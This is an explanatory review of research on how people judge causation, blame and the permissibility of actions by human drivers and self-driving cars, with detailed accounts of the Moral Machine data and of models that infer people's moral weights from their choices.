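In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, Gerstenberg and colleagues propose that people judge causation by mental simulation. To decide whether one billiard ball caused another to go into a pocket, people imagine how the second ball would have moved if the first had been absent. The surer they are that the result would have been different, the more they regard the first ball as the cause. The model predicted participants' judgements better than one based on features of what actually happened. The test for intention is similar, but it removes something from the agent's plan rather than from the world.

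Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021), in *Moral dynamics*, built a model of moral judgement from intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. The psychology starts with a simple equation:

U = R − C

A rational agent acts only if the reward from the outcome is greater than the effort of bringing it about. If a man puts 3 units of effort into shoving someone into a fire, hurting that person must be worth at least 3 units to him. If he puts in only 1 unit, we can infer only that it was worth at least 1. An early draft of *Moral Dynamics*, by Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, treats the badness of an act as proportional to the total effort the agent puts into causing the harm. Unrelated effort, such as running in circles beforehand, doesn't count. The published version adds the action's causal role.

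Participants watched short animations with an agent, a patient and a fireball. The patient could not see the fireball and would burn if they touched it, but the agent could see it and was immune. The agent might push the patient into the fireball, push the fireball into the patient, or do nothing. Because a physics engine produced the movements, the researchers could calculate how much force the agent used.

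In the first experiment, 46 participants compared 11 pairs of clips and chose the clip in each pair in which the agent behaved worse. They chose the clip in which the agent made more effort 79% of the time. Most participants chose it in ten of the pairs, but only 26% did in the eleventh, so effort alone does not explain all their judgements.

The second experiment compared the theory with a rival called moral kinematics, in which people judge directly from visual features such as distance and contact. One group rated the agent's effort in 17 clips and another judged how bad the agent was. A model combining effort and causation correlated with the moral judgements at 0.91. A model with eight visual features correlated at 0.97, but it also had more parameters with which to fit the data. When the researchers estimated how well each model would predict judgements it had not been fitted to, they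 could not tell which was better. The visual model best explained the judgements of 18 of the 41 participants, more than any other model. Whether the agent moved correlated with the average judgements at 0.92 on its own.

The third experiment gives clearer evidence. The researchers used some participants' ratings of effort and causation to predict how responsible other participants held the agent. These ratings predicted responsibility judgements better than the visual features did, by about three times the standard error of the difference. People do seem to judge responsibility by what an action reveals about an agent and by what it caused, though a few visible cues may predict simple judgements of badness nearly as well as such ratings do.

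Effort is a poor guide to intention in a driving dilemma. Turning the wheel towards a child takes about the same force as turning it towards a wall, whether a driver or a steering motor does it. Somebody who sees a car swerve has to judge intention from where the car went and what it could have done instead.

### Whom do people blame when a car crashes?

Judging whether an act was permissible is different from judging who is to blame. In a review of research on moral judgement, Malle (2021) distinguishes evaluations of something as good or bad, judgements about norms, judgements that an act was wrong, and blame. A person can be blamed for an accident even if nobody made a choice that people would consider forbidden. Experiments on cars and drivers may therefore produce conflicting results simply because participants made different kinds of judgement.

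People also don't always take intentions into account. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, argue that people look for information about a wrongdoer's intentions when accuracy and future cooperation are worth the mental effort and the social risk. The weight they give that information also varies. For example, evidence that a harm was unintended counts for more if a relative caused it than if a stranger did. On this view, the permissibility formula's fixed weight of 0.8 could be right for Hank but wrong for a driver in a crash.

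In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) tested whether people want self-driving cars and human drivers to do the same things. They showed participants two possible manoeuvres and asked which was more acceptable. In the first study, 184 people watched dilemmas in virtual reality as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. They chose between children and a larger group of adults, between pedestrians on the pavement and a larger group on the road, and between pedestrians and the people in the car. Whether a human or a computer was driving made no statistically significant difference in any of the three dilemmas.

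The second study, with 368 people and simpler animations, found some differences between judgements of self-driving cars and human drivers. When two pedestrians stood in the car's path and a third stood to the side, participants who saw the scene as one of the two wanted a self-driving car to swerve, but accepted swerving by a human driver only when at least three people were in the way. When swerving meant hitting a train and endangering the occupant, approval of swerving by a self-driving car rose clearly when there were two pedestrians instead of one. For human drivers, observers' approval rose clearly only at four pedestrians, while participants who took the pedestrians' viewpoint already favoured swerving for one. Kallioinen and colleagues conclude that people judge drivers and cars largely alike, with a somewhat stronger wish for cars to minimise harm. The evidence for that stronger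 wish is thin, because there was no overall difference between cars and drivers, only differences at particular combinations of viewpoint and numbers.

Mayer, Buchner and Bell (2023), in *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, asked people to evaluate an action that the car or driver had already taken. Each of their scenarios pitted one person in the car against one, two or five pedestrians. Participants rated the action from 1, "very reprehensible", to 6, "very justifiable". In the first experiment, with 360 people, human drivers' actions scored 3.64 on average and those of self-driving cars 3.18. The second, with 755 people, added a self-driving car whose "intelligent driving system" had the name Alina. These were its average ratings:

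| Who dies | Human driver | "Alina" | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person in the car, to save one pedestrian | 3.79 | 3.50 | 3.24 |
| The person in the car, to save two pedestrians | 3.94 | 3.75 | 3.43 |
| The person in the car, to save five pedestrians | 4.18 | 4.00 | 3.71 |
| One pedestrian | 3.12 | 2.84 | 2.62 |
| Two pedestrians | 2.81 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| Five pedestrians | 2.47 | 2.08 | 1.91 |

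Participants ranked the six actions in the same order for all three agents, but the unnamed car always scored between 0.47 and 0.56 points below the human driver, as if participants had applied the same moral weights and then subtracted about half a point for being a machine. In the first experiment, the gap was wider when the person in the car died, which suggested special admiration for a driver who sacrifices himself, but this difference did not reappear in the larger second experiment. The average gap was about half as large for the named car, Alina. Mayer and colleagues could not tell whether the name, the description or some assumption about the system's abilities caused this.

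These dilemmas contain no driving errors, but *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* reports two studies of crashes caused by mistakes. The studies compared complex situations, which demand fast calculation, with novel ones, which computers handle badly. Participants blamed machine drivers more than human drivers in both, even though one might expect more leniency towards a machine in a novel situation. The differences were small on a 100-point scale.

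People assign blame differently when a human and a machine share the driving. In the experiments in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), one of the two was the main driver and the other could intervene. When the main driver made a mistake and the other failed to correct it, participants blamed the machine less than they blamed the machine in a fully autonomous car, which received an average blame rating of about 76 out of 100. A simple counterfactual test doesn't explain this drop, because either driver could have prevented the death and so both count as causes. Perceived skill doesn't explain it either, since participants rated humans and machines as equally competent. Participants also assigned some blame to people who had no control, such as the passenger of a fully autonomous car.

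This tendency can be unfair to drivers. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, point out that people find it hard to stay alert while a car drives itself and then take over at once when it fails. Yet the public tends to hold the driver mainly responsible, even for crashes the driver could not reasonably have avoided. A model that predicted this blame accurately would reproduce the unfairness.

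*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites two studies with differing results. In one, people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident. In the other, they judged an automated crash more harshly. The paper also describes an experiment about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but endanger a child. Participants blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either. A constant penalty for being a machine cannot explain this pattern, because it would add the same blame to both actions and leave the difference between them unchanged.

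### What could a car intend?

An engineer could apply the removal test to a car more directly than an observer can apply it to a person. If the car's software chooses a manoeuvre by comparing numbers for the expected outcomes, the engineer can delete one of those numbers and see whether the car would still do the same thing. If a car swerves into a wall to avoid three pedestrians, it would have swerved even if its passenger had been safe, so the passenger's injury is a side effect. If it steered into a cyclist because the collision would slow it down before it reached the pedestrians, hitting the cyclist would be part of the plan. An outcome is "intended" in this sense if the plan depends on it, so the term can apply to a car that has no desires or ill will.

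That sense of "intention" is not enough for the permissibility formula, which relies heavily on suspected ill will. If we assume that a car never wants anybody dead, and set the probability of intended harm on an ordinary side track to zero, the formula gives a probability of 0.87 that people find it permissible to kill one person to save five, and 0.76 that they find it permissible to kill five to save one. For a human agent the figures were 0.81 and 0.22. Without suspected malice, then, the number of deaths makes little difference to the formula's result. Mayer and colleagues' participants did care about the number of deaths, and gave their lowest rating to a car that killed five pedestrians to save one occupant.

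One possible fix is to give intention less weight and lives more weight when the agent is a machine. Another is to assume that people consider the intentions of the car's makers. As Mayer and colleagues note, a human driver has a split second to react, whereas a company programs its cars in advance, so people may more easily suspect the company of bad intent. The prior would then describe what manufacturers want, for instance to protect their customers at other people's expense. To choose between these fixes, researchers would have to ask participants what they think the car or its makers were trying to do, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked about Hank.

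Moral weights probably carry over from human drivers to self-driving cars better than judgements of intention do. If people rate every manoeuvre half a point lower when a self-driving car makes it, the penalty cancels out when they compare two manoeuvres, because a choice rule uses only the difference in utility. A model fitted to judgements of human drivers could then predict which manoeuvre people would prefer for a car, but it would overestimate how favourably they would judge it. Kim and colleagues did not have to transfer weights from human drivers, because visitors to the Moral Machine answered questions about self-driving cars.

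## How were moral weights inferred from the Moral Machine's answers?

Visitors to the Moral Machine saw two pictures, one for each option in a driving dilemma, and clicked on the option they thought a self-driving car should choose. A single click doesn't show how much moral weight a visitor gives to each feature of the dilemma. Someone who saves a boy and lets an elderly man die may care about age, or about the red signal the man ignored, or may dislike swerving. To separate these reasons, researchers need many answers to dilemmas that combine the features in different ways.

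### How the site built its dilemmas

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used twenty characters in its dilemmas: a man, a woman, a boy, a girl, an elderly man and woman, a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, male and female doctors, executives and athletes, a large man and woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each dilemma had two groups of one to five characters. Either both groups were crossing the road, or one was inside the car and would die if it hit a concrete barrier. Pedestrians crossed on green, on red, or where there was no signal.

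The site presented its dilemmas in sessions of thirteen. Twelve of these tested sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives, with two dilemmas for each. In an age dilemma, the site paired every younger character with an older one of the same sex, such as a boy with an elderly man. In a dilemma about numbers, one group had the same characters as the other, plus some extra ones. The site then chose at random which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was in the car, and what the signals showed. The thirteenth dilemma was completely random. Excluding that one, there were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor was very unlikely to see the same one twice.

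Randomising the circumstances separates the possible reasons for a choice. Over millions of age dilemmas, the younger and older groups were on the car's path about equally often, and crossed on red about equally often. If visitors still spared the younger group more often, neither the signals nor a dislike of swerving could explain this.

### What did people choose on average?

Awad and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories between June 2016 and December 2017. Kim and colleagues report that the site had collected over 30 million responses from over 3 million people by October 2017. The two teams probably counted respondents differently, since the later data set has more answers but fewer people.

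Awad and colleagues report the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that respondents spare a group when one of the group's features changes and everything else varies as it did on the site. The AMCE would be 0 if respondents chose at random. For being young instead of old, it is 0.49. Exactly one group survives each dilemma, so the two groups' probabilities of being spared must add up to 1. Respondents therefore spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%.

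The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The next strongest were for sparing pedestrians who were crossing legally, people of higher status, fit people, women, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest was for staying on course, with an AMCE of 0.06, which means that, other things being equal, respondents chose to stay about 53% of the time and to swerve about 47%.

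An AMCE depends on which comparisons the experiment includes. In these data, a group of younger characters always faced a group of older ones. Awad and colleagues point out that if the site had also included just as many dilemmas between two groups of similar age, the AMCE for age would have been about half as large, even with no change in respondents' attitudes to age, because they can't favour the young when both groups are young.

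They also compared single characters, using the completely random dilemmas in which one side had only one character. Respondents were most likely to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. Their probability of sparing a girl was 0.15 higher than for an adult man or woman, and their probability of sparing a cat was 0.16 lower. The criminal ranked between the dog and the cat. These effects aren't comparable with the much larger 0.49 for age, because the other side in the random dilemmas could have up to five characters of any kind, and who they were often mattered more than the single character's age.

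Several checks suggest that the site's design did not distort these averages much. The AMCEs were similar for dilemmas early and late in a session, and for pictures on the left and right of the screen. Visitors saw a written description of the characters only if they asked for it, and the effects were larger among those who read it. Some visitors who did not read it may have failed to recognise characters such as the executive, which would make the published AMCEs a little too low.

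### Who answered, and where?

The respondents had all chosen to visit the site. Of those who filled in its optional survey, about 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. To test how much this mattered in the United States, Awad and colleagues grouped respondents by age, sex, income and education, then reweighted the answers so that each group counted in proportion to its share of a large census survey. Only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably. This correction assumes that visitors to the site resemble people in the same group who never visited it, which Awad and colleagues call a strong assumption.

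Moral preferences differed little by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion among the 492,921 respondents whose survey answers were analysed. None of these traits changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1, and none reversed a preference. For example, both men and women favoured sparing female characters, though women did so more strongly.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues calculated the nine AMCEs separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then grouped the countries using an algorithm that repeatedly merges the most similar ones. This produced three main clusters.

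| Cluster | Typical members | Distinctive preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Between the other two on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for the young and for people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories once under French leadership | Stronger preference for the young, women, the fit and people of higher status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

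All three clusters favoured pedestrians over passengers, and legal over illegal crossing, to about the same extent. But the preference for legal crossing was weaker in countries with lower incomes and weaker rule of law. Awad and colleagues suggest that people there are more used to seeing others break rules. Countries that differed more from the United States culturally also tended to differ more from it in their moral preferences, with a correlation of 0.49. The researchers take such patterns as a sign that the answers reflect real cultural differences, even though the respondents selected themselves.

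These averages don't show how much individuals disagree. The AMCE of 0.49 for age could arise if every respondent spared the young three times out of four, or if three-quarters of them always spared the young and the rest always spared the old. We also can't add AMCEs to predict a choice between, say, a boy crossing on red and an elderly woman crossing on green, because their sum can exceed 1 and so can't be a probability. Kim and colleagues instead estimate moral weights for each respondent, and add up the weights before turning the sum into a probability.

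### From characters to a probability

Kim and colleagues represent the outcome of each choice as a vector, a list of 24 numbers. Twenty of them count how many of each type of character the choice saves, and the other four are for circumstances such as being a passenger or crossing on red. In the opening dilemma, swerving saves two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing on red, so its vector has a 2 for elderly man, a 1 for elderly woman and a 3 for crossing on red. The vector for staying on course has a 1 each for man, woman and boy.

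A matrix with 18 rows and 24 columns then converts characters into features. Each row is a feature, each column is an entry of the vector, and each cell is 1 if the feature applies and 0 if it doesn't. This is the part of the matrix needed here:

| Feature | Man | Woman | Boy | Elderly man | Elderly woman | Crossing on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Young | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
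| Old | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Crossing on red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

To count a feature, we multiply each number in the vector by the cell for that character in the feature's row, and add up the results. For swerving, "old" comes to 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. In symbols, the model is:

u(Θ) = wᵀAΘ

U = u(Θ₁) − u(Θ₀)

P(swerve) = 1/(1 + e^(−U))

Θ (theta) is the vector of those saved, with Θ₁ for swerving and Θ₀ for staying, and A is the matrix. The respondent's moral weights are w, and multiplying by wᵀ multiplies each feature's count by its weight and adds the results. The last line is the logistic choice rule.

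Suppose a respondent gives a saved person a weight of 0.5 for being human, 0.4 for being young, −0.2 for being old, −0.3 for crossing on red, and zero for every other feature, such as being female or a passenger.

| Feature | Moral weight | Number saved by swerving | Number saved by staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Young | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Old | −0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Crossing on red | −0.3 | 3 | 0 |
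| **Utility** | | **0** | **1.9** |

The difference, U, is −1.9, and the probability that she chooses to swerve is 1/(1 + e^1.9) = 0.13.

Features let the model apply what it learns about one character to others. If a respondent saves a female doctor instead of a man, the probable weights of both "doctor" and "female" rise, which changes the prediction for a male doctor or a girl. A model with a separate weight for each character would learn only about female doctors and men. But features also restrict what the model can express, because the weight for being female adds the same amount for a girl as for an elderly woman, even if a respondent favours women only among the young.

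### Does the model count swerving or intention?

The equations contain no separate term for swerving. Kim and colleagues say that the vector describes the characters saved, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing on green or red. If the vector includes nothing else, the model must assign swerving a probability of 0.50 whenever the two groups have the same features, whereas the average respondent slightly prefers staying on course.

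A modeller can easily correct this by adding an entry that is 1 for the swerving option and 0 for the staying option, and estimating a weight for it like any other. One of the matrix's four columns that don't represent characters could hold such an entry, although Kim and colleagues don't mention one. A weight of about −0.12 would reproduce a 53% to 47% split between otherwise equal options. It would lower our respondent's probability of swerving only from 0.13 to 0.12. The entry would matter much more for a respondent who followed the rule that the car should always go straight on, because no set of weights on the victims alone can represent that rule.

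Intention is harder to add. The vector records only who survives, so it can't distinguish the footbridge case from the side track, and Kim and colleagues have nothing like the influence diagrams of the 2015 model. Their data also wouldn't help them estimate a weight for intention, because in the standard dilemmas the victims are in the car's path and the car never needs to hit someone to save the others.

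The Moral Machine had a "Classic" mode with three trolley dilemmas, including the footbridge and the loop track. Awad and colleagues did not analyse the answers to these dilemmas in their article.

### How does a group steady the estimate for one person?

Thirteen answers are too few to determine 18 weights, so the model uses other people's answers as well. It assumes that the weights of each person i come from a distribution for that person's group g:

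wᵢ ~ Normal(wᵍ, Σᵍ)

As in the 2017 learning theory, people's weights follow a bell curve around the norm, wᵍ, of their group, which could be a country, a region or a culture. The covariance matrix Σᵍ (sigma) sets how widely the weights vary and which ones tend to rise and fall together.

Information about the group can change the estimate of a member's weight, such as the extra value of a child compared with an adult. In this example, we assume that the group norm is known to be 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two-thirds of members have weights between 0.5 and 1.5. Each answer is a choice between one child and one adult who are otherwise alike. The table gives the weight that best fits the answers alone and the most probable weight if we also take the group into account.

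| The respondent's answers | Best weight from the answers alone | Most probable weight, given the group |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 |
| Saves the child in 2 of 2 | No upper limit | 1.12 |
| Saves the child in 8 of 8 | No upper limit | 1.40 |
| Saves the child in 3 of 8 | −0.51 | 0.50 |
| Saves the child in 30 of 80 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

If someone saves the child in all eight cases, any very large weight fits her answers. Without a group or some other prior, the estimate would grow without limit, and the model would give her no chance of ever saving an adult. The group keeps the estimate at 1.40, which gives her a 20% chance of saving the adult next time. For the person who saved the child in only three of eight cases, the model attributes part of the departure from the norm to chance and still gives her a 62% chance of saving the child next time. After 80 answers in the same proportion,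 her own answers outweigh the group's influence, and the estimate becomes negative.

An unusual person therefore looks more typical than she is until she has given many answers. The more the group's members agree, the closer her estimate stays to the group's norm. If the standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the estimate after three answers out of eight would be −0.23. We would learn much less about age from eight real answers than in this example, because they would be spread over all the features, so the case with two answers is closer to what the Moral Machine provides.

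In practice nobody knows the group norm beforehand. Kim and colleagues estimate it, the covariances and everyone's weights together:

P(w, wᵍ, Σᵍ | Θ, Y) ∝ P(Θ, Y | w) P(w | wᵍ, Σᵍ) P(wᵍ) P(Σᵍ)

Y stands for the answers, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the probability of the answers given the individuals' weights, calculated by multiplying the choice-rule probabilities for every answer. The second is the probability of those weights given the group's norm and spread. The last two are priors on the norm and the covariances. The prior on the norm centres every weight on zero, so before any answers are included, the model doesn't favour children, doctors or anybody else.

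### What do the covariances add?

The diagonal of Σᵍ gives the variance of each weight, or how much the members disagree about that feature. The other cells give the covariances between pairs of weights. For example, Kim and colleagues expect that people who give more weight to infancy also tend to give more weight to pregnancy.

Suppose, for example, that in some group the average weight is 0.8 for infancy and 0.6 for pregnancy, both weights have a standard deviation of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.8. If a respondent's answers show that her weight for infancy is 1.3, which is 0.5 above the average, the model estimates her weight for pregnancy as 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.0, even if none of her dilemmas included a pregnant woman. The standard deviation of that estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.3. If the correlation were zero, her choices about babies would not affect the estimate, which would stay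 at 0.6.

The covariances are useful only if the model can learn them, and there are many. To illustrate the method, Kim and colleagues took a random sample of 99 Danish respondents, who had given 1,287 answers. The model has to estimate 18 weights for each respondent, 18 averages for the group, and 171 different variances and covariances. That makes 1,971 unknowns, more than the number of answers. A Bayesian model can still produce estimates, because the priors and the group structure make most combinations of values improbable, but some of those estimates will depend more on the model's assumptions than on the respondents' answers.

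The result was a group norm for the sample, a covariance matrix, and individual weights, which differed among the three respondents Kim and colleagues picked as examples. Without an independent measure of these people's values, the natural way to check the weights is to test whether they predict answers that weren't used to infer them.

### Does each part of the model improve its predictions?

To test the model's predictions, Kim and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 respondents who had completed a session and kept each person's first 13 answers. From these respondents they sampled groups of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the remaining five. The training data therefore ranged from 32 answers for 4 people to 1,024 for 128 people.

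They compared it with three simpler models, each of which lacks some of its parts.

| Model | What has a weight | Whose weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shared character weights | 24 characters and circumstances | One set for everybody |
| Shared feature weights | 18 features | One set for everybody |
| Unconnected individuals | 18 features | A separate set for each person, learned only from that person's answers |
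| Full hierarchical model | 18 features | A separate set for each person, connected by the group norm and covariances |

The full model's accuracy rose steadily as the number of people grew, and the two models with shared weights also improved. The model of unconnected individuals did not improve, and could not have, because it learns about each person only from that person's own answers, and the number of those stayed at eight.

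The two models with shared weights differ only in whether they put weights on characters or on features, so the gap between them measures the gain from using features. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap between the model with shared feature weights and the full model to individual differences, and the gap between the model of unconnected individuals and the full model to the group norm. But only the full model has covariances, which may account for part of either gap. Measuring how much would require a fifth model with individual weights and a group norm but no covariances.

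The test treats each sample as one group, although Kim and colleagues drew the respondents at random from the whole site rather than from a single country or culture. It is evidence that strangers' answers help to predict a person's own, but it doesn't show whether compatriots' answers would help more, as the idea of a cultural group norm suggests. If Danish weights cluster around a Danish norm, a model that sorts people by country should predict better than one that puts them all together. Kim and colleagues could have compared the two models using the same 10,000 respondents.

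The number of answers per person also stayed at eight throughout, so the experiment measures how prediction improves with more people, but not how quickly the model learns one person's values. The second measure would matter more for a car that had to learn its owner's values from a few questions.

### Do harder dilemmas take longer?

To test response times, Kim and colleagues took 22,451 judgements by 1,727 respondents in the United States and excluded any that had taken more than two minutes. After inferring each person's weights, they calculated the probability p of swerving in each dilemma and defined the certainty of the decision as the distance between p and 0.5. For our respondent in the opening dilemma, p is 0.13 and certainty is 0.37. If she valued the two options equally, certainty would be 0.

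Respondents were slower on average when certainty was low, as expected if they compare two utilities. Kim and colleagues see this as evidence that the model describes how people resolve dilemmas.

But people who don't add up weights could produce the same pattern. A respondent might go through a list of rules, checking first whether one group consists of pets, then which group is larger, then who is crossing legally, and stopping as soon as a rule gives an answer. She would be quick when the first rule decides and slow when the third does. A weighted sum fitted to her answers would give more weight to being human than to crossing legally, so it would assign high certainty to her quick answers and low certainty to her slow ones. The pictures may also contribute, because two groups of four people take longer to look at than a man and a cat. An experiment could separate these explanations by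 varying the difference in utility while holding the number of characters and the deciding rule constant.

Response times are still useful for estimating weights. Kim and colleagues suggest that a quick choice reveals a large difference in value between the options, which the choice alone doesn't. They add that a learner should infer that a slow, "wrong" decision was probably a mistake. But the model's only standard of right and wrong is the respondent's other answers, so a slow, surprising choice may be a mistake or may mean that the person found the options almost equally good.

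Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, include response time in their model. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence for the two options accumulates noisily until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the person then chooses. The drift is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards one threshold. In this model, it depends on the person's weights for the features. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing an option follows the same logistic curve as before, with U equal to twice the threshold times the drift.

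In that version, response times add information to what we learn from choices. A hasty person with a threshold of 1 and a drift of 0.5 has a U of 1, and so does a cautious person with a threshold of 2 and a drift of 0.25. Both choose the option they favour with probability 0.73, so we could not tell them apart from their choices alone. But the cautious person takes four times as long on average, and from this we can infer that her preference is only half as strong. The researchers fitted their version to 6,500 decisions by 500 respondents, and report in a one-page abstract that it predicted both choices and response times.

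Kim's master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles* (2018), likewise treats response time as one of three mechanisms that help a learner infer values quickly. The other two are abstraction from characters to features and the relation between individuals and their society. The preprint described above did not use response time in its inference.

The aim also changed between the preprint and the version that the Association for Computing Machinery published in December 2018. The preprint's abstract introduces a model of moral decision making, while Kim and colleagues' published abstract introduces a model "for building moral autonomous vehicles". The published abstract also makes a stronger claim, that the model infers people's preferences "rapidly and accurately", where the preprint's abstract refers to a "useful description" of a person's values. The preprint's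 experiments support the claim about speed only in that accuracy grew as more people joined the group. They test accuracy by predicting five more answers from each person on the same website.

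## How well do fitted models predict people's choices, and what do they miss?

Kim and colleagues gave each respondent separate moral weights and tested their model on groups of at most 128 people. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, instead fitted one set of weights to everybody, using 15,226,477 judgements from the Moral Machine. They wanted to find out which features a model needs to predict people's choices well. They used only dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, so their results don't cover passengers.

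They started with three models of v, the value of saving a group. The first adds up utilities:

v = Σᵢ uᵢ lᵢ

Here uᵢ is the utility of one character of type i, such as a girl or a dog, and lᵢ is the number of them in the group. Agrawal and colleagues call this model "utilitarian", although the weights need not be a utilitarian's. The second model, which they call "deontological", ignores who is in the group and uses only principles:

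v = Σₘ λₘ fₘ

The number fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to the group and 0 if it doesn't, and λₘ (lambda) is the principle's strength. There are two principles, a penalty if the car has to swerve to save the group and a penalty if the group is crossing illegally. The third model is a hybrid that adds the two sums, which gives it 22 weights. All three use the logistic choice rule, with U equal to the value of saving the left group minus the value of saving the right group.

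### Correcting a model against a neural network

Researchers usually improve a model by looking at its residuals, the gaps between its predictions and the data, and asking what the largest ones have in common. This works badly with millions of judgements, because the largest residuals may come from faulty data.

The hybrid model's prediction was furthest from the data in a dilemma where the car was heading towards a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 people, 99.4% chose to kill the humans, while the model had predicted 11.5%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, in which only 11.3% to 25.5% of people made that choice. They concluded that the data were noisy and the model was about right. But chance can't explain a gap this big. If the true figure were 17%, about 95% of samples of 649 people would fall between 14% and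 20%. A recording fault, or one visitor submitting the same answer hundreds of times, seems more likely.

Their solution, scientific regret minimization, compares the simple model with a neural network trained on the same judgements. The network has over three thousand parameters and makes no assumptions about moral principles. It learns from similar dilemmas together, so one odd result has little effect on its predictions. For the dilemma with the dog and three cats, it predicted 16.8%. The researchers then find the dilemmas where the simple model differs most from the network, work out what feature is missing, add it, and repeat until the two predict about equally well. "Regret" refers to errors that a better model could have avoided.

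The mathematical argument treats each observation y as the true value f plus random noise with variance σ². If g is the simple model's prediction, its average squared gap from the data is

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The first term on the right is the error worth correcting, and σ² is noise. If h is the network's prediction, the average squared gap between the network and the simple model is

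E[(h − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(h − f)] + E[(h − f)²]

The last two terms depend on the network's error, h − f, which shrinks as the network gets more data. Once they add up to less than σ², the network is a better guide than the data. Nobody knows f for real judgements, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had reached this point when the network began to outpredict the simple models. The network needed more than 100,000 judgements to do so in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier paper by the same three researchers. However, a network that smooths over faulty data can also smooth over a real peculiarity of a single dilemma.

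One error found this way in the earlier paper involves a pregnant woman crossing illegally in the car's path and a cat crossing legally on the other side. About 78% of people saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the simple model predicted only 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in utility between a woman and a cat. People evidently give little weight to a human's illegal crossing when the alternative is to save a cat. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that favours humans in any dilemma between humans and animals. They added another that favours the young over the old after finding errors about age.

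These are two of the Moral Machine's six contrasts, and the researchers also added the other four: numbers, sex, fitness and status. In later rounds, they added contrasts such as doctors against other people, and let the effects of swerving and signals differ from one contrast to another. Agrawal and colleagues class all of these as deontological principles, although favouring thin people is hardly a moral rule in the way that "save the human" might be. In the equations, a principle is just a yes-or-no feature of a group.

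It is also unclear how far these principles apply outside the website. Respondents may have noticed which contrast a dilemma was testing and based their answer on it, which they might not do if they saw an ordinary mixed crowd.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* applies the same method to a study of non-moral choices between options with several attributes. It uses Centaur, a large model of human behaviour, as the reference model and arrives at an interpretable model that predicts the choices as well as Centaur does.

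### What does 77% accuracy mean?

Agrawal and colleagues fitted each model to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest. Accuracy is the share of judgements for which the model gave the chosen option the higher probability. The table also gives the area under the curve (AUC). If we pick at random one judgement that saved the left group and one that saved the right, the AUC is the chance that the model gave "left" a higher probability for the first. Guessing would score 0.5 on both measures.

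| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Principles only ("deontological") | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| Utilities only ("utilitarian") | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| Hybrid | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Hybrid with the six contrasts | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| Final interpretable model | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Ceiling, from looking up the majority's choice | 0.804 | 0.890 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the simple hybrid. All the later additions together produced 12 more correct predictions per thousand. An automatic search through combinations of two and three features did worse than the researchers' own additions. It started with 1,562 features and kept 181, but its accuracy was only 0.758.

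People disagree about these dilemmas, which limits how accurate a model can be, so an accuracy of 0.768 is not necessarily poor. If 75% of respondents save a boy and 25% save a man, a model that makes the same prediction for everybody can't be right more than 75% of the time. The ceiling in the table is the accuracy of predicting the majority's choice in every dilemma.

The ceiling is too high, because Agrawal and colleagues scored the majority choice against the same answers that determined it. Suppose people are evenly split on a dilemma and only three have answered it. All three will agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so on average 75% of the answers will match the majority. Yet nobody could predict the next person's answer better than half the time. The final model, at 0.768, may therefore be closer to the true limit than the ceiling of 0.804 suggests.

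Accuracy also does not reflect a model's confidence. A model that gives the favoured option a probability of 0.51 scores as well as one that gives it 0.90, even if 90% of people choose that option. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the network's probabilities with the proportions of people who made each choice, and the two matched almost exactly on average.

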